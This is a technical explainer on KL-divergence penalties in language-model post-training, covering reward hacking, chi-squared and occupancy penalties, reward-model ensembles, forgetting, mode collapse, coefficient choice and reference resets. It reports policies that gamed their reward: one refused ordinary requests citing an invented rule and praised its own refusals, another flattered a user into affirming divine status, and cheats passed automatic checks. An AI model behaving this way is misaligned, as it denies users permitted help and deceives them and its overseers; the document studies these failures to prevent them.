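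Training rarely samples such extreme responses by chance. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step would sample a one-in-a-million response about once. But a policy can also reach a hack gradually, if each partial version earns a slightly higher score than the last.

### Hacking at every penalty strength tested

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of the penalty. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 14B parameters learned to predict these scores, then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

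With judges that scored responses without reasoning first, every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. Most reached the maximum score from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Llama 8B policies trained with the 14B judge and KL coefficients (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all ended in similar reward hacking.

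The 14B judge's agreement with the gold judge was 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so it was not obviously bad. But the test covers only one judge and one policy. GRPO's normalization also weakens the effect of a fixed β once most scores are near 9 and differ little. The result is good evidence that commonly used values of β can fail, but a much larger β might still have prevented the decline.

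Reward hacking also occurred with judges that reasoned before scoring, even though the gold judge's scores kept rising. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text praising the refusal. The gold judge rated these responses highly, and so did GPT-4.1 on a creative writing benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The runs show that a fairly small policy can discover an elaborate hack, and that a rising gold reward doesn't prove responses are getting better when the gold judge is itself a model. None of the runs had a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have helped.

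### Penalizing rare responses more strongly

Making a response 10,000 times as likely adds only 9.2 to the log-ratio that a KL penalty uses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

χ² = average over the policy's responses of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1.

In the opening example, the KL divergence is 0.08 but χ² is about 100.

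Their argument assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, across the reference model's responses. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − ρ². Moving from the reference model to the policy can change the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

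In the opening example, suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 and the proxy is exact except for the faulty response. That response raises the proxy's variance to 2, so ρ is about 0.71. The proxy gain is 7.07 standard deviations and the subtracted term is also 7.07, so the hack has no net gain under an objective that subtracts this term.

The theorem doesn't show that any policy can make the bracket positive, and nobody knows ρ for real human preferences. It also applies only when both rewards have finite variance, which excludes the heaviest-tailed rewards.

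For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also penalize divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and what it does there, instead of divergence between individual choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose level ended up far outside the healthy range. Only the occupancy penalty detects this. For a chatbot answering one prompt, the two penalties are equivalent because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

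The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. The occupancy figures are for the better of two versions of that penalty, one based on states alone and one on states and actions. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
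| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same | 16.94 |

In the pandemic and glucose tasks, most of the improvement came from using occupancy. Switching from KL to chi-squared made little difference in those tasks but mattered much more in the grid world.

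The RLHF test used a 1.4B policy, a 70M proxy reward model and an 8B gold model. The chi-squared penalty was much less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL penalty. Policies trained with chi-squared beat the reference policy at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas those trained with KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at the best KL coefficient, one of the five runs hacked the reward and won only 12% of comparisons with the reference policy, while every run at the best chi-squared coefficient won at least 52%.

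However, Laidlaw and colleagues implemented their KL penalty by putting the k3 estimator in the loss, which should restrain strange, high-scoring text less than the correct gradient would. The chi-squared penalty thus outperformed a common implementation of the KL penalty in their RLHF test, but its advantage over a correct implementation might be smaller.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests a different replacement for the KL penalty, which penalizes large gradients instead of distance from a reference model. Gradient regularization clearly beat both the KL penalty and reference resets when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, resets did slightly better.

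### Why reward-model ensembles share errors

All these penalties leave the reward model's errors in place. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge and argues for improving the reward itself. One way to do that is to combine the scores of several reward models (an ensemble).

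The way the scores are combined can change which response ranks higher. Suppose five models score a bad response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, and all of them score a good response 2. The bad response has the higher average, 2.6 to 2, but the good response ranks higher if we use the minimum score, 2 to 1, or the average minus half the variance, 2 to −2.5.

Experiments by Coste and colleagues fit this example. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of five reward models improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, though, optimizing the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimization. During PPO, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the average, but only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for disagreement, which suggests the policy was exploiting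 whichever model overrated its outputs. Without a KL penalty, even the more conservative ways of combining the models' scores reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it.

The five models in each ensemble shared the same pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether shared pretraining makes reward models too similar. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models. They also added a small term to the training objective to keep the scores centered near zero. Without it, each model's scores could have had a different zero point for each prompt, which would have made their minimum or median meaningless.

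The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At 3B parameters, for example, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But models from different pretraining runs gave different responses the top score out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant replies. RLHF increased this disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles that shared pretraining. Both kinds of ensemble beat single models.

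Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent some hacks. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Pretraining the reward models separately doesn't remove biases in the preference data they share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles and the KL penalty complement each other, because a better reward improves the trade-off between reward and KL.

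Averaging more reward models can't remove an error they share. If each model's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with variance 1, averaging five models reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.2, but no number of models can bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the optimal policy approaches the one that fits the models' shared, biased reward.

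### What does the KL curve reveal?

Lambert describes very different reward hacks. Some policies repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score, while others write long, confident answers that are no more helpful. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users so much that it affirmed one person's claim to be both a god and a prophet. If we assume that the policy otherwise keeps the reference model's relative probabilities, a simple calculation shows how differently such behaviors can affect the KL divergence.

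| Change from the reference model | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Long answers go from 30% of responses to 100% | 1.20 |
| Flattery goes from 20% to 90% | 1.15 |
| A one-in-a-million phrase appears in every response | 13.8 |
| The same phrase appears in 1% of responses | 0.08 |

The first two changes would be obvious to users but add less KL than choosing the best of 16 responses, which can add as much as 1.8 nats. A sudden rise in KL is a useful warning, and Lambert notes that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. But low, steady KL is only weak evidence that the policy isn't flattering people or padding its answers.

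Sometimes the penalty preserves a hack. Suppose a correct solution and a cheat both pass an automatic check and earn a reward of 1. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. If 10% of the reference model's passing responses are cheats, 10% of the optimal policy's will be too, whatever β is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which training had pushed hacking below the reference model's level. Raising β to 0.3 removed the improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

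Recording the largest log-ratios as well as their average would reveal the phrase that appears in 1% of responses, because those responses have a log-ratio of 9.2 and the rest are close to zero. The flattery has a log-ratio of only 1.5, so it wouldn't stand out, and finding it requires reading samples or scoring them with a judge that doesn't also give flattery high scores.

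## What does a model lose as it drifts?

A model can lose abilities and variety during training even when the reward is correct and there is no reward hacking. A reward for right answers to math problems does nothing to keep the policy good at translation, or to preserve several ways of solving a problem when one is enough. In practice, the KL penalty protects abilities unreliably and does little to keep responses varied, even though the reference model still has everything the policy could lose.

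### Why a larger β didn't repair InstructGPT

When InstructGPT's policies got worse on public benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β from its default of 0.02 to 2.0, but the losses on DROP and SQuAD, two reading comprehension tests, remained.

A likely reason is that the penalty only applies to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which all came from users of OpenAI's API. A change to the weights that barely affects responses to those prompts can still affect how well the model does on a reading test. In addition, the reference was the SFT model, so even a very large β could only keep the policy at that model and couldn't restore anything already lost in supervised fine-tuning.

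Mixing in pretraining updates worked much better. The full objective was

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · average of log π(x) over pretraining text,

where γ sets the weight of the added term. This term is the ordinary next-token objective from pretraining. It equals a constant minus γ times the KL divergence of the policy from the distribution of pretraining text, so it is a KL penalty too. But it applies to general text instead of users' prompts, and it averages over the data instead of the policy's own responses. Labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it. The main drawback is practical, since a team needs suitable pretraining data and has to feed it into the run.

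### Why does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under the two methods. They trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model separately on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can in simulation. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

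With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat as scores on the new task improved. With supervised fine-tuning, scores on the old tasks fell, most sharply in the math runs, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops on the old ones. On the chemistry questions, supervised fine-tuning had the same trade-off in models with 3B, 7B and 14B parameters.

The team also used a tiny image classifier, because finding the cause required far more runs than is practical with language models. The classifier first learned to recognize clothing and handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many different policies were equally good. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

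In the small classifier, a quadratic curve in KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and runs of both training methods fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

These fits use KL(π_0 ‖ π), where π_0 is the original model, measured on prompts from the *new* task. This is the reverse of the usual penalty, so it rises much more when the policy stops giving responses that the original model often gave. The choice of direction mattered little in the small classifier, where the usual direction still explained 93% of the variation.

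The best evidence that divergence matters, whatever the training method, comes from a supervised fine-tuning experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the original classifier. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

To find out why reinforcement learning normally stays closer, the team compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

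| | Learns from correct and wrong responses | Learns from correct responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the policy's own responses | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Trains on a fixed set of responses | SimPO | supervised fine-tuning |

Both methods in the top row caused little forgetting, while those in the bottom row caused much more. The advantage therefore comes from training on responses that the current policy generates (on-policy data), not from learning what to avoid. An update on such data shifts probability among responses the policy already gives, whereas training on a fixed dataset can shift probability toward text the policy would rarely produce.

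Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1B to 8B parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks and measured the average loss in score on the other two tasks, a math test and two safety tests. The table gives the results for the 8B Llama model in percentage points. A negative loss means the other scores improved on average.

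| Training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and GRPO without one had similar gains and losses in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty therefore can't be the main reason that reinforcement learning forgets so little.

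Supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting even with slightly stale data, when the model generated new training responses only at the start of each epoch. It caused a lot when all the responses came from the initial model. This is encouraging for asynchronous training, although Chen and colleagues didn't test asynchronous reinforcement learning. In a simulation with simple bell curves, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new task was far enough from what the policy already did.

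### Do equally good responses stay equally likely?

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the correct policy closest to the original model. Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions. If the policy can represent any distribution, this closest policy is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up, so the correct answers keep their relative probabilities.

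*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a flaw in the objective. In mode collapse, a policy gives almost all its probability to one kind of response when several would be good. By the earlier formula, the penalized optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(reward difference/β), so two equally rewarded responses keep the reference model's odds at every β.

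Suppose A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while all other responses are wrong and earn 0:

| | A | B | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 36.4% | 4.0% | 59.5% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 58.4% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.02% |

A stays nine times as likely as B at every β. Lowering β removes wrong answers but does not make B, the rarer correct answer, more likely relative to A.

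"Collapse" is a strong word for this case, since B becomes five times as likely as before, and the chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts rises from 18% to 65%. The objective just does not make the correct answers more evenly balanced. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues choose this distribution, with wrong answers removed and the odds among correct ones preserved, as their training target.

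Unequal rewards are a more serious problem. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10^43. Reward models rarely give two responses the same score, so with such a small β the optimal policy produces practically a single response per prompt. A larger β doesn't guarantee balance either. If A's reward in the example were 0.9 instead of 1, the two responses would be equally likely only at β ≈ 0.046. At β = 0.1, A would still be 3.3 times as likely as B, and at β = 0.01, B would be about 2,400 times as likely as A.

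Real training can lose more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3B model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum would have kept the starting odds, but across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. A plausible explanation is that whichever answer comes up more often gets reinforced more often, and when β is small, the KL penalty is too weak to restore the starting odds.

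Removing the KL penalty wouldn't prevent this collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward drives the collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) likewise notes that training on reward alone can collapse a model onto one best response. This fits the formula, in which the penalty preserves the reference model's variety among equally good answers but can't add any.

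Reversing the direction of the penalty may help somewhat. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that policies trained with the usual direction settled on one style of solution, while those trained with the reverse direction kept several. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the reverse direction also allows collapse when reward differences are large relative to β. With a difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the best strategy must get at least 99.1% of the probability, even if the reference model gave it only 10%. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy under either direction keeps the reference odds, so any difference in that case must arise during training. A likely cause is that the reverse direction penalizes dropping common responses more heavily.

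GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward, using a method called MARA. It picks one good response as an anchor and gives each rarer good response a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer it is under the reference model. In the example at β = 0.1, B's bonus is 0.1 · log 9 ≈ 0.22, and the optimal policy then gives A and B about 50% each. On open-ended questions, a 1.7B model gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per question before training, 4.0 after GRPO, and 4.1 or 4.6 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Rewards from a separate reward model also rose. However, a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell by a similar amount with GRPO and MARA, so the evidence for greater variety is mixed.

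A KL curve would hardly show this kind of loss. In the example, removing all the wrong answers brings the KL to 1.61 nats. Also dropping B, so that the policy always answers A, raises it only to 1.71.

### What does a measured KL predict about lost abilities?

Chen and colleagues checked the relation from *RL's Razor* in their own runs, using the same direction of KL. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. GRPO was low on both, as expected, but the pattern was less reliable among supervised runs. For a 1B Llama model:

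| Training task and data | KL from the original model | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, model's own responses | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| General knowledge, a 70B model's responses | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| Countdown, model's own responses | 796.7 | 25.3 points |
| Countdown, a 70B model's responses | 1,254.7 | 24.2 points |

On each task, the run with the larger divergence forgot slightly less. Across tasks, a divergence about 30 times as large came with less forgetting. Each estimate used only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of this, but a KL threshold that works for one task may not suit another.

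Even an accurate prediction of average forgetting could miss the loss of a single ability. Kumar and colleagues trained vision-language models on navigation, medical questions or puzzles, then tested them on ten other benchmarks. One 2B model trained with GRPO reached 99.8% on the medical questions but lost 67% of its original score on its worst benchmark. In 20 of 68 runs, the average score changed by less than 5%, while the score on the worst benchmark fell by more than 20%.

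Their remedy, content-free anchoring (CFA), measures drift on text that has nothing to do with the new task:

1. Before training, they generate 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens.
2. The reference model processes them once. At each position, the system stores the average embedding of the predicted next token, a list of numbers in which similar tokens have similar values. The reference model can then leave GPU memory.
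3. During training, the policy processes some of the same sequences at each step, and a penalty grows with the squared distance between its average embeddings and the stored ones. Positions where the reference model was choosing among a few likely tokens count most.

Random text can work as anchors because weight changes that damage an unrelated ability often also change the model's predictions on gibberish. Kumar and colleagues prove that anchors protect an ability only to the extent that they detect the weight changes that harm it, whether or not the anchors resemble that ability. In a test on navigation, 320 real examples gave nearly the full benefit that real examples could provide. Random anchors needed 640 to match that, and then did better on the worst benchmark.

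The table compares CFA with GRPO plus a KL penalty, by the relative change on each model's worst benchmark:

| Model and training task | GRPO with KL | CFA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B, navigation | −33.2% | −3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, medical | −36.0% | −0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, puzzles | −7.8% | −5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, navigation | −14.2% | −3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, medical | −7.6% | −1.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, medical | −52.7% | −3.6% |

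CFA also learned more from training. On navigation with the 2B model, it reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for GRPO with KL. Part of that gap may come from GSPO, the method CFA was added to. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses, and it reached 78.7% on its own. The KL runs also used β values of only 0.001 to 0.01, so a stronger penalty might have prevented more of the loss. Most configurations were run only once.

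CFA needs more computation than a KL penalty because the policy has to train on the anchors at every step. Yet it lengthened each step by about 11%, compared with 37% for the KL penalty. The 37% is unusually high, as discussed earlier, so CFA may not be faster than a well-implemented KL penalty. Random anchors are also less effective at protecting abilities close to the new task, because training has to change some of the same behavior. Four text-only models forgot far less to begin with, so the case for CFA is much stronger for vision-language models.

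For a text model trained on its own responses, a small KL on the new task is therefore reasonable evidence that the model has lost little on average. A small KL doesn't show which abilities have suffered, and a large KL doesn't reliably indicate how much the model has forgotten. A team that cares about a particular ability has to test it directly.

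## How is the KL coefficient chosen and adjusted?

Published values of the KL coefficient, β, differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and some recipes set it to 0. Copying a value between systems can make the penalty many times stronger or weaker, because β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence from the reference model, and systems differ in how they measure both quantities. Teams therefore have to find β by experiment, or choose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it.

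### β only has meaning relative to the reward

The penalized optimum depends on the rewards and β only through their ratio, so doubling β and every reward leaves it unchanged. The size of β therefore matters only relative to the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt.

If those rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ under the reference model, multiplying the curve by exp(reward/β) moves its center up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The optimum's KL divergence from the reference model is then

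KL = σ² / (2β²), or equivalently β = σ / √(2 · KL).

With σ = 1, a distance of 10 nats requires a β of about 0.22. At β = 0.02, the optimum would be 1,250 nats away, with an average reward 50 standard deviations above the starting point, which no real response could reach. With such a small β, a run usually ends long before the policy gets near the optimum, so the learning rate and number of steps largely determine how far the policy drifts.

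A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 behaves differently because it has a maximum. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy solves it half the time at β ≈ 0.072 and practically always at β = 0.03. Lowering β from 0.03 to 0.001 then hardly changes the optimal policy and mainly weakens the penalty on drift that doesn't affect the reward.

Transforming the reward also changes the effect of a given β. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes PPO runs with a log-sigmoid transformation, which compresses differences between high scores. Scores of 2 and 4, for example, differ by only 0.11 after the transformation. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by about 500 million with the raw scores and by 3 with the transformed ones. To reach matching KL values, the harmlessness runs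 used β values of 0.169 to 0.32 with the raw reward and 0.032 to 0.222 with the transformed one. No single factor converts β from one reward to the other, because the transformation barely changes differences between low scores.

### What else has to match?

Two published values of β are comparable only if several other choices agree:

- **Reward normalization.** GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. If half the attempts at a problem are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so relative to the original reward the penalty is half as strong as β suggests. If 1 attempt in 16 is correct, it is about a quarter as strong.
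- **Estimator and placement.** Putting k3 in the loss leads to a different optimum than subtracting k1 from the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by an importance ratio, which changes the effect of a given β again.
- **Summing or averaging over tokens.** If the code subtracts the average penalty over 1,000 tokens instead of the sum, β has to be 1,000 times larger for the same effect.
- **Learning rate and run length.** In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), a 1B Llama model trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with no penalty, but needed 10⁻⁷ at β = 0.04 because training was highly unstable at higher rates. A difference between those two runs can't be due to β alone.

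A paper's printed formula doesn't always show how the KL term was computed, or whether it was used at all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) writes the k3 estimator of the KL in terms of the probabilities of whole responses. This would give enormous values on long responses, so the formula is probably shorthand for a calculation on each token. *DeepTool* (2026) prints a GRPO loss with a KL term but lists its coefficient β as 0.0, so the term has no effect.

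The table also includes *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and *Euston* (2026), which describes training an 8B model not to go along with false mathematical claims.

| Source | Year | β | Reward | Reward scaling | Penalty in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | 0.1 or 0.03 | learned | mean 0, variance 1 | reward |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 0.02 | learned | shifted only | reward |
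| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | 0.001 | learned | none | reward |
| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B | 2023 | 0.01 | learned | whitened | reward |
| *Llama 2*, 34B and 70B | 2023 | 0.005 | learned | whitened | reward |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | 0.04 | learned | by group | loss |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | 0.001 | mostly verifiable | by group | loss |
| open-instruct, from Lambert | 2026 | 0.05 | depends on the run | depends on the run | loss |
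| *Euston* | 2026 | 0.001 | verifiable | by group | loss |

Whitening means shifting and rescaling the scores to a standard mean and spread. Meta found it important for stability and for balancing the scores against the KL penalty.

The KL penalties of the two 2022 assistants, InstructGPT and the one trained by Bai and colleagues, are the easiest to compare because both were subtracted from unrescaled Bradley–Terry scores. InstructGPT's penalty was about 20 times as strong. Ouyang and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best for InstructGPT, while 0 and 2 both did poorly. Bai and colleagues suspected that they needed no penalty at all. One possible reason for the difference is that their reward models had up to 52B parameters, compared with 6B for InstructGPT, and larger reward models tolerate more optimization.

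The 40-fold gap between the two DeepSeek papers is harder to interpret. Both used GRPO, but *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward and capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while *DeepSeek-R1* relied mainly on answer checks, set the cap at 32,768 tokens or higher, and regularly replaced its reference model. Not every 2026 recipe used a tiny value. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) lists β = 0.02 for GRPO with a reward weighted 0.7 for correctness, 0.2 for a learned model and 0.1 for formatting.

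### Adjusting β to reach a target KL

Even when every other setting is the same, β doesn't fully determine how far a run drifts. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they instead chose a target KL and adjusted β at every step:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

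new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error).

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" sets the target KL to 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment. If the target is 6 and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5. This is capped at 0.2, so the KL coefficient β grows by 2% in that step. If the KL stays that high, β grows about sevenfold in 100 steps. Without the cap, β would grow by 5% a step and more than 130-fold over the same 100 steps.

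A KL target in nats doesn't depend on the reward scale. If a team doubles all its rewards, the controller settles on a β twice as large. But the team still has to choose the target, and the right one depends on how far the policy can drift before the reward model, given its training data, becomes unreliable.

The controller can also overshoot. At the start of a run the KL is close to zero, so β falls by 2% a step. If the policy takes 100 steps to approach the target, β will have dropped to 13% of its initial value by then, and the policy will be changing quickly with only a weak penalty to slow it down. β then has to rise for a long time before the KL returns to the target.

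*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run that may have failed in this way. The controller started at β = 0.05, and the reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had drifted so far that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger KL.

A controller still needs tuning. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes searching over starting KL coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarding runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because higher divergence tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

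The original PPO paper penalized distance from the pre-update policy and adjusted β with a blunter rule. The rule doubles β if the KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it if the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5. Three doublings raise β eightfold, an increase that would take the controller of Ziegler and colleagues more than 100 steps. Fast changes suit PPO's penalty because the distance resets to zero at each update, so a new β takes effect at once. But distance from a fixed reference model builds up over hundreds of updates, so repeated doubling could make β far too large before the policy had time to move back toward the reference.

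Lagrangian control starts from a constraint, which is to maximize the reward while keeping the KL at or below a limit K. It subtracts β · (KL − K) from the reward and raises β for as long as the policy exceeds the limit:

new β = max(0, β + η · (KL − K)),

where η is a step size. With K = 6, a KL of 9 and η = 0.001, β rises by 0.003 a step, whether it is currently 0.01 or 1. This means that η has to suit the reward scale, whereas a percentage change works at any scale. On the other hand, β can reach exactly zero when the policy stays within the limit.

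Lambert notes that later work on constrained reinforcement learning used full PID controllers to set the multiplier. The Lagrangian rule is only the integral part of such a controller, since β accumulates past errors. The proportional part responds to the current error, and the derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshoot.

### Why did teams go back to small fixed values?

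Most recipes now use a small fixed β or none. The TRL library deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite, according to Lambert, and open-instruct uses a constant β of 0.05.

One likely reason for keeping β constant is that verifiable rewards have a fixed scale, so a value that works in one run is more likely to work in the next. A constant β also keeps the objective constant. When a controller changes β during a PPO run with the penalty in the reward, the critic has to relearn its reward predictions. A controller also makes the KL curve less informative, because it holds the KL near the target even when something is going wrong, and the problem appears as a change in β instead.

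When β is small, developers usually need another way to prevent overoptimization. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because its developers found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. *Llama 2* describes runs of 200 to 400 iterations, with evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

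### Resetting the reference model

A fixed reference model can become a poor anchor in a very long run, because a good policy may be far from the starting one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that skipped supervised fine-tuning, for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. This was meant to let the policy explore further while keeping training stable. Resetting the reference only requires copying one set of weights, but an asynchronous system must also recompute the reference log-probabilities of any rollouts waiting for training.

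Resetting the reference model lets the policy's total drift grow even when β stays the same. In the toy problem from the first section, β is 0.5, and the reference model gives a probability of 0.1 to the better of two responses, which has a reward of 1. The table shows what happens when the policy reaches its optimum in each stage and the reference model is then reset to that policy.

| Stage | Probability of the better response | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model |
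|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 2.15 |

The logged KL gets smaller at each stage, while the policy keeps moving away from the original model. A team that resets the reference model should keep the original weights and occasionally measure the policy's distance from them. This takes far less compute than running a second reference model at every step.

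By the formula for repeated stages, R1-Zero's 26 stages would have the same optimum as a single run at β ≈ 0.00004. The stages were probably too short to reach their optima, so this number is only a rough guide to how little the penalty limited total drift. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence that resets are compatible with large gains, but it doesn't show that the resets helped without a matching run that kept a fixed reference.

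*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares GRPO, AGRO and GGPO by using each to train a 1.7B Qwen3 model for 8,000 updates at β = 0.01. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Method | Fixed reference | Reset every 160 updates | Reset every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| AGRO | 41.5% | 45.1% | 43.9% |
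| GGPO | 33.0% | 46.6% | 45.0% |

Resets made no difference to GRPO, which suggests that the penalty wasn't limiting its performance. They took GGPO from the worst result to the best. Most of these figures come from a single random seed, but a gap of almost 14 points is unlikely to be noise. Whether resets help therefore depends on how strongly the method ties the policy to its reference. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier work on asynchronous training, in which regular resets closed the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

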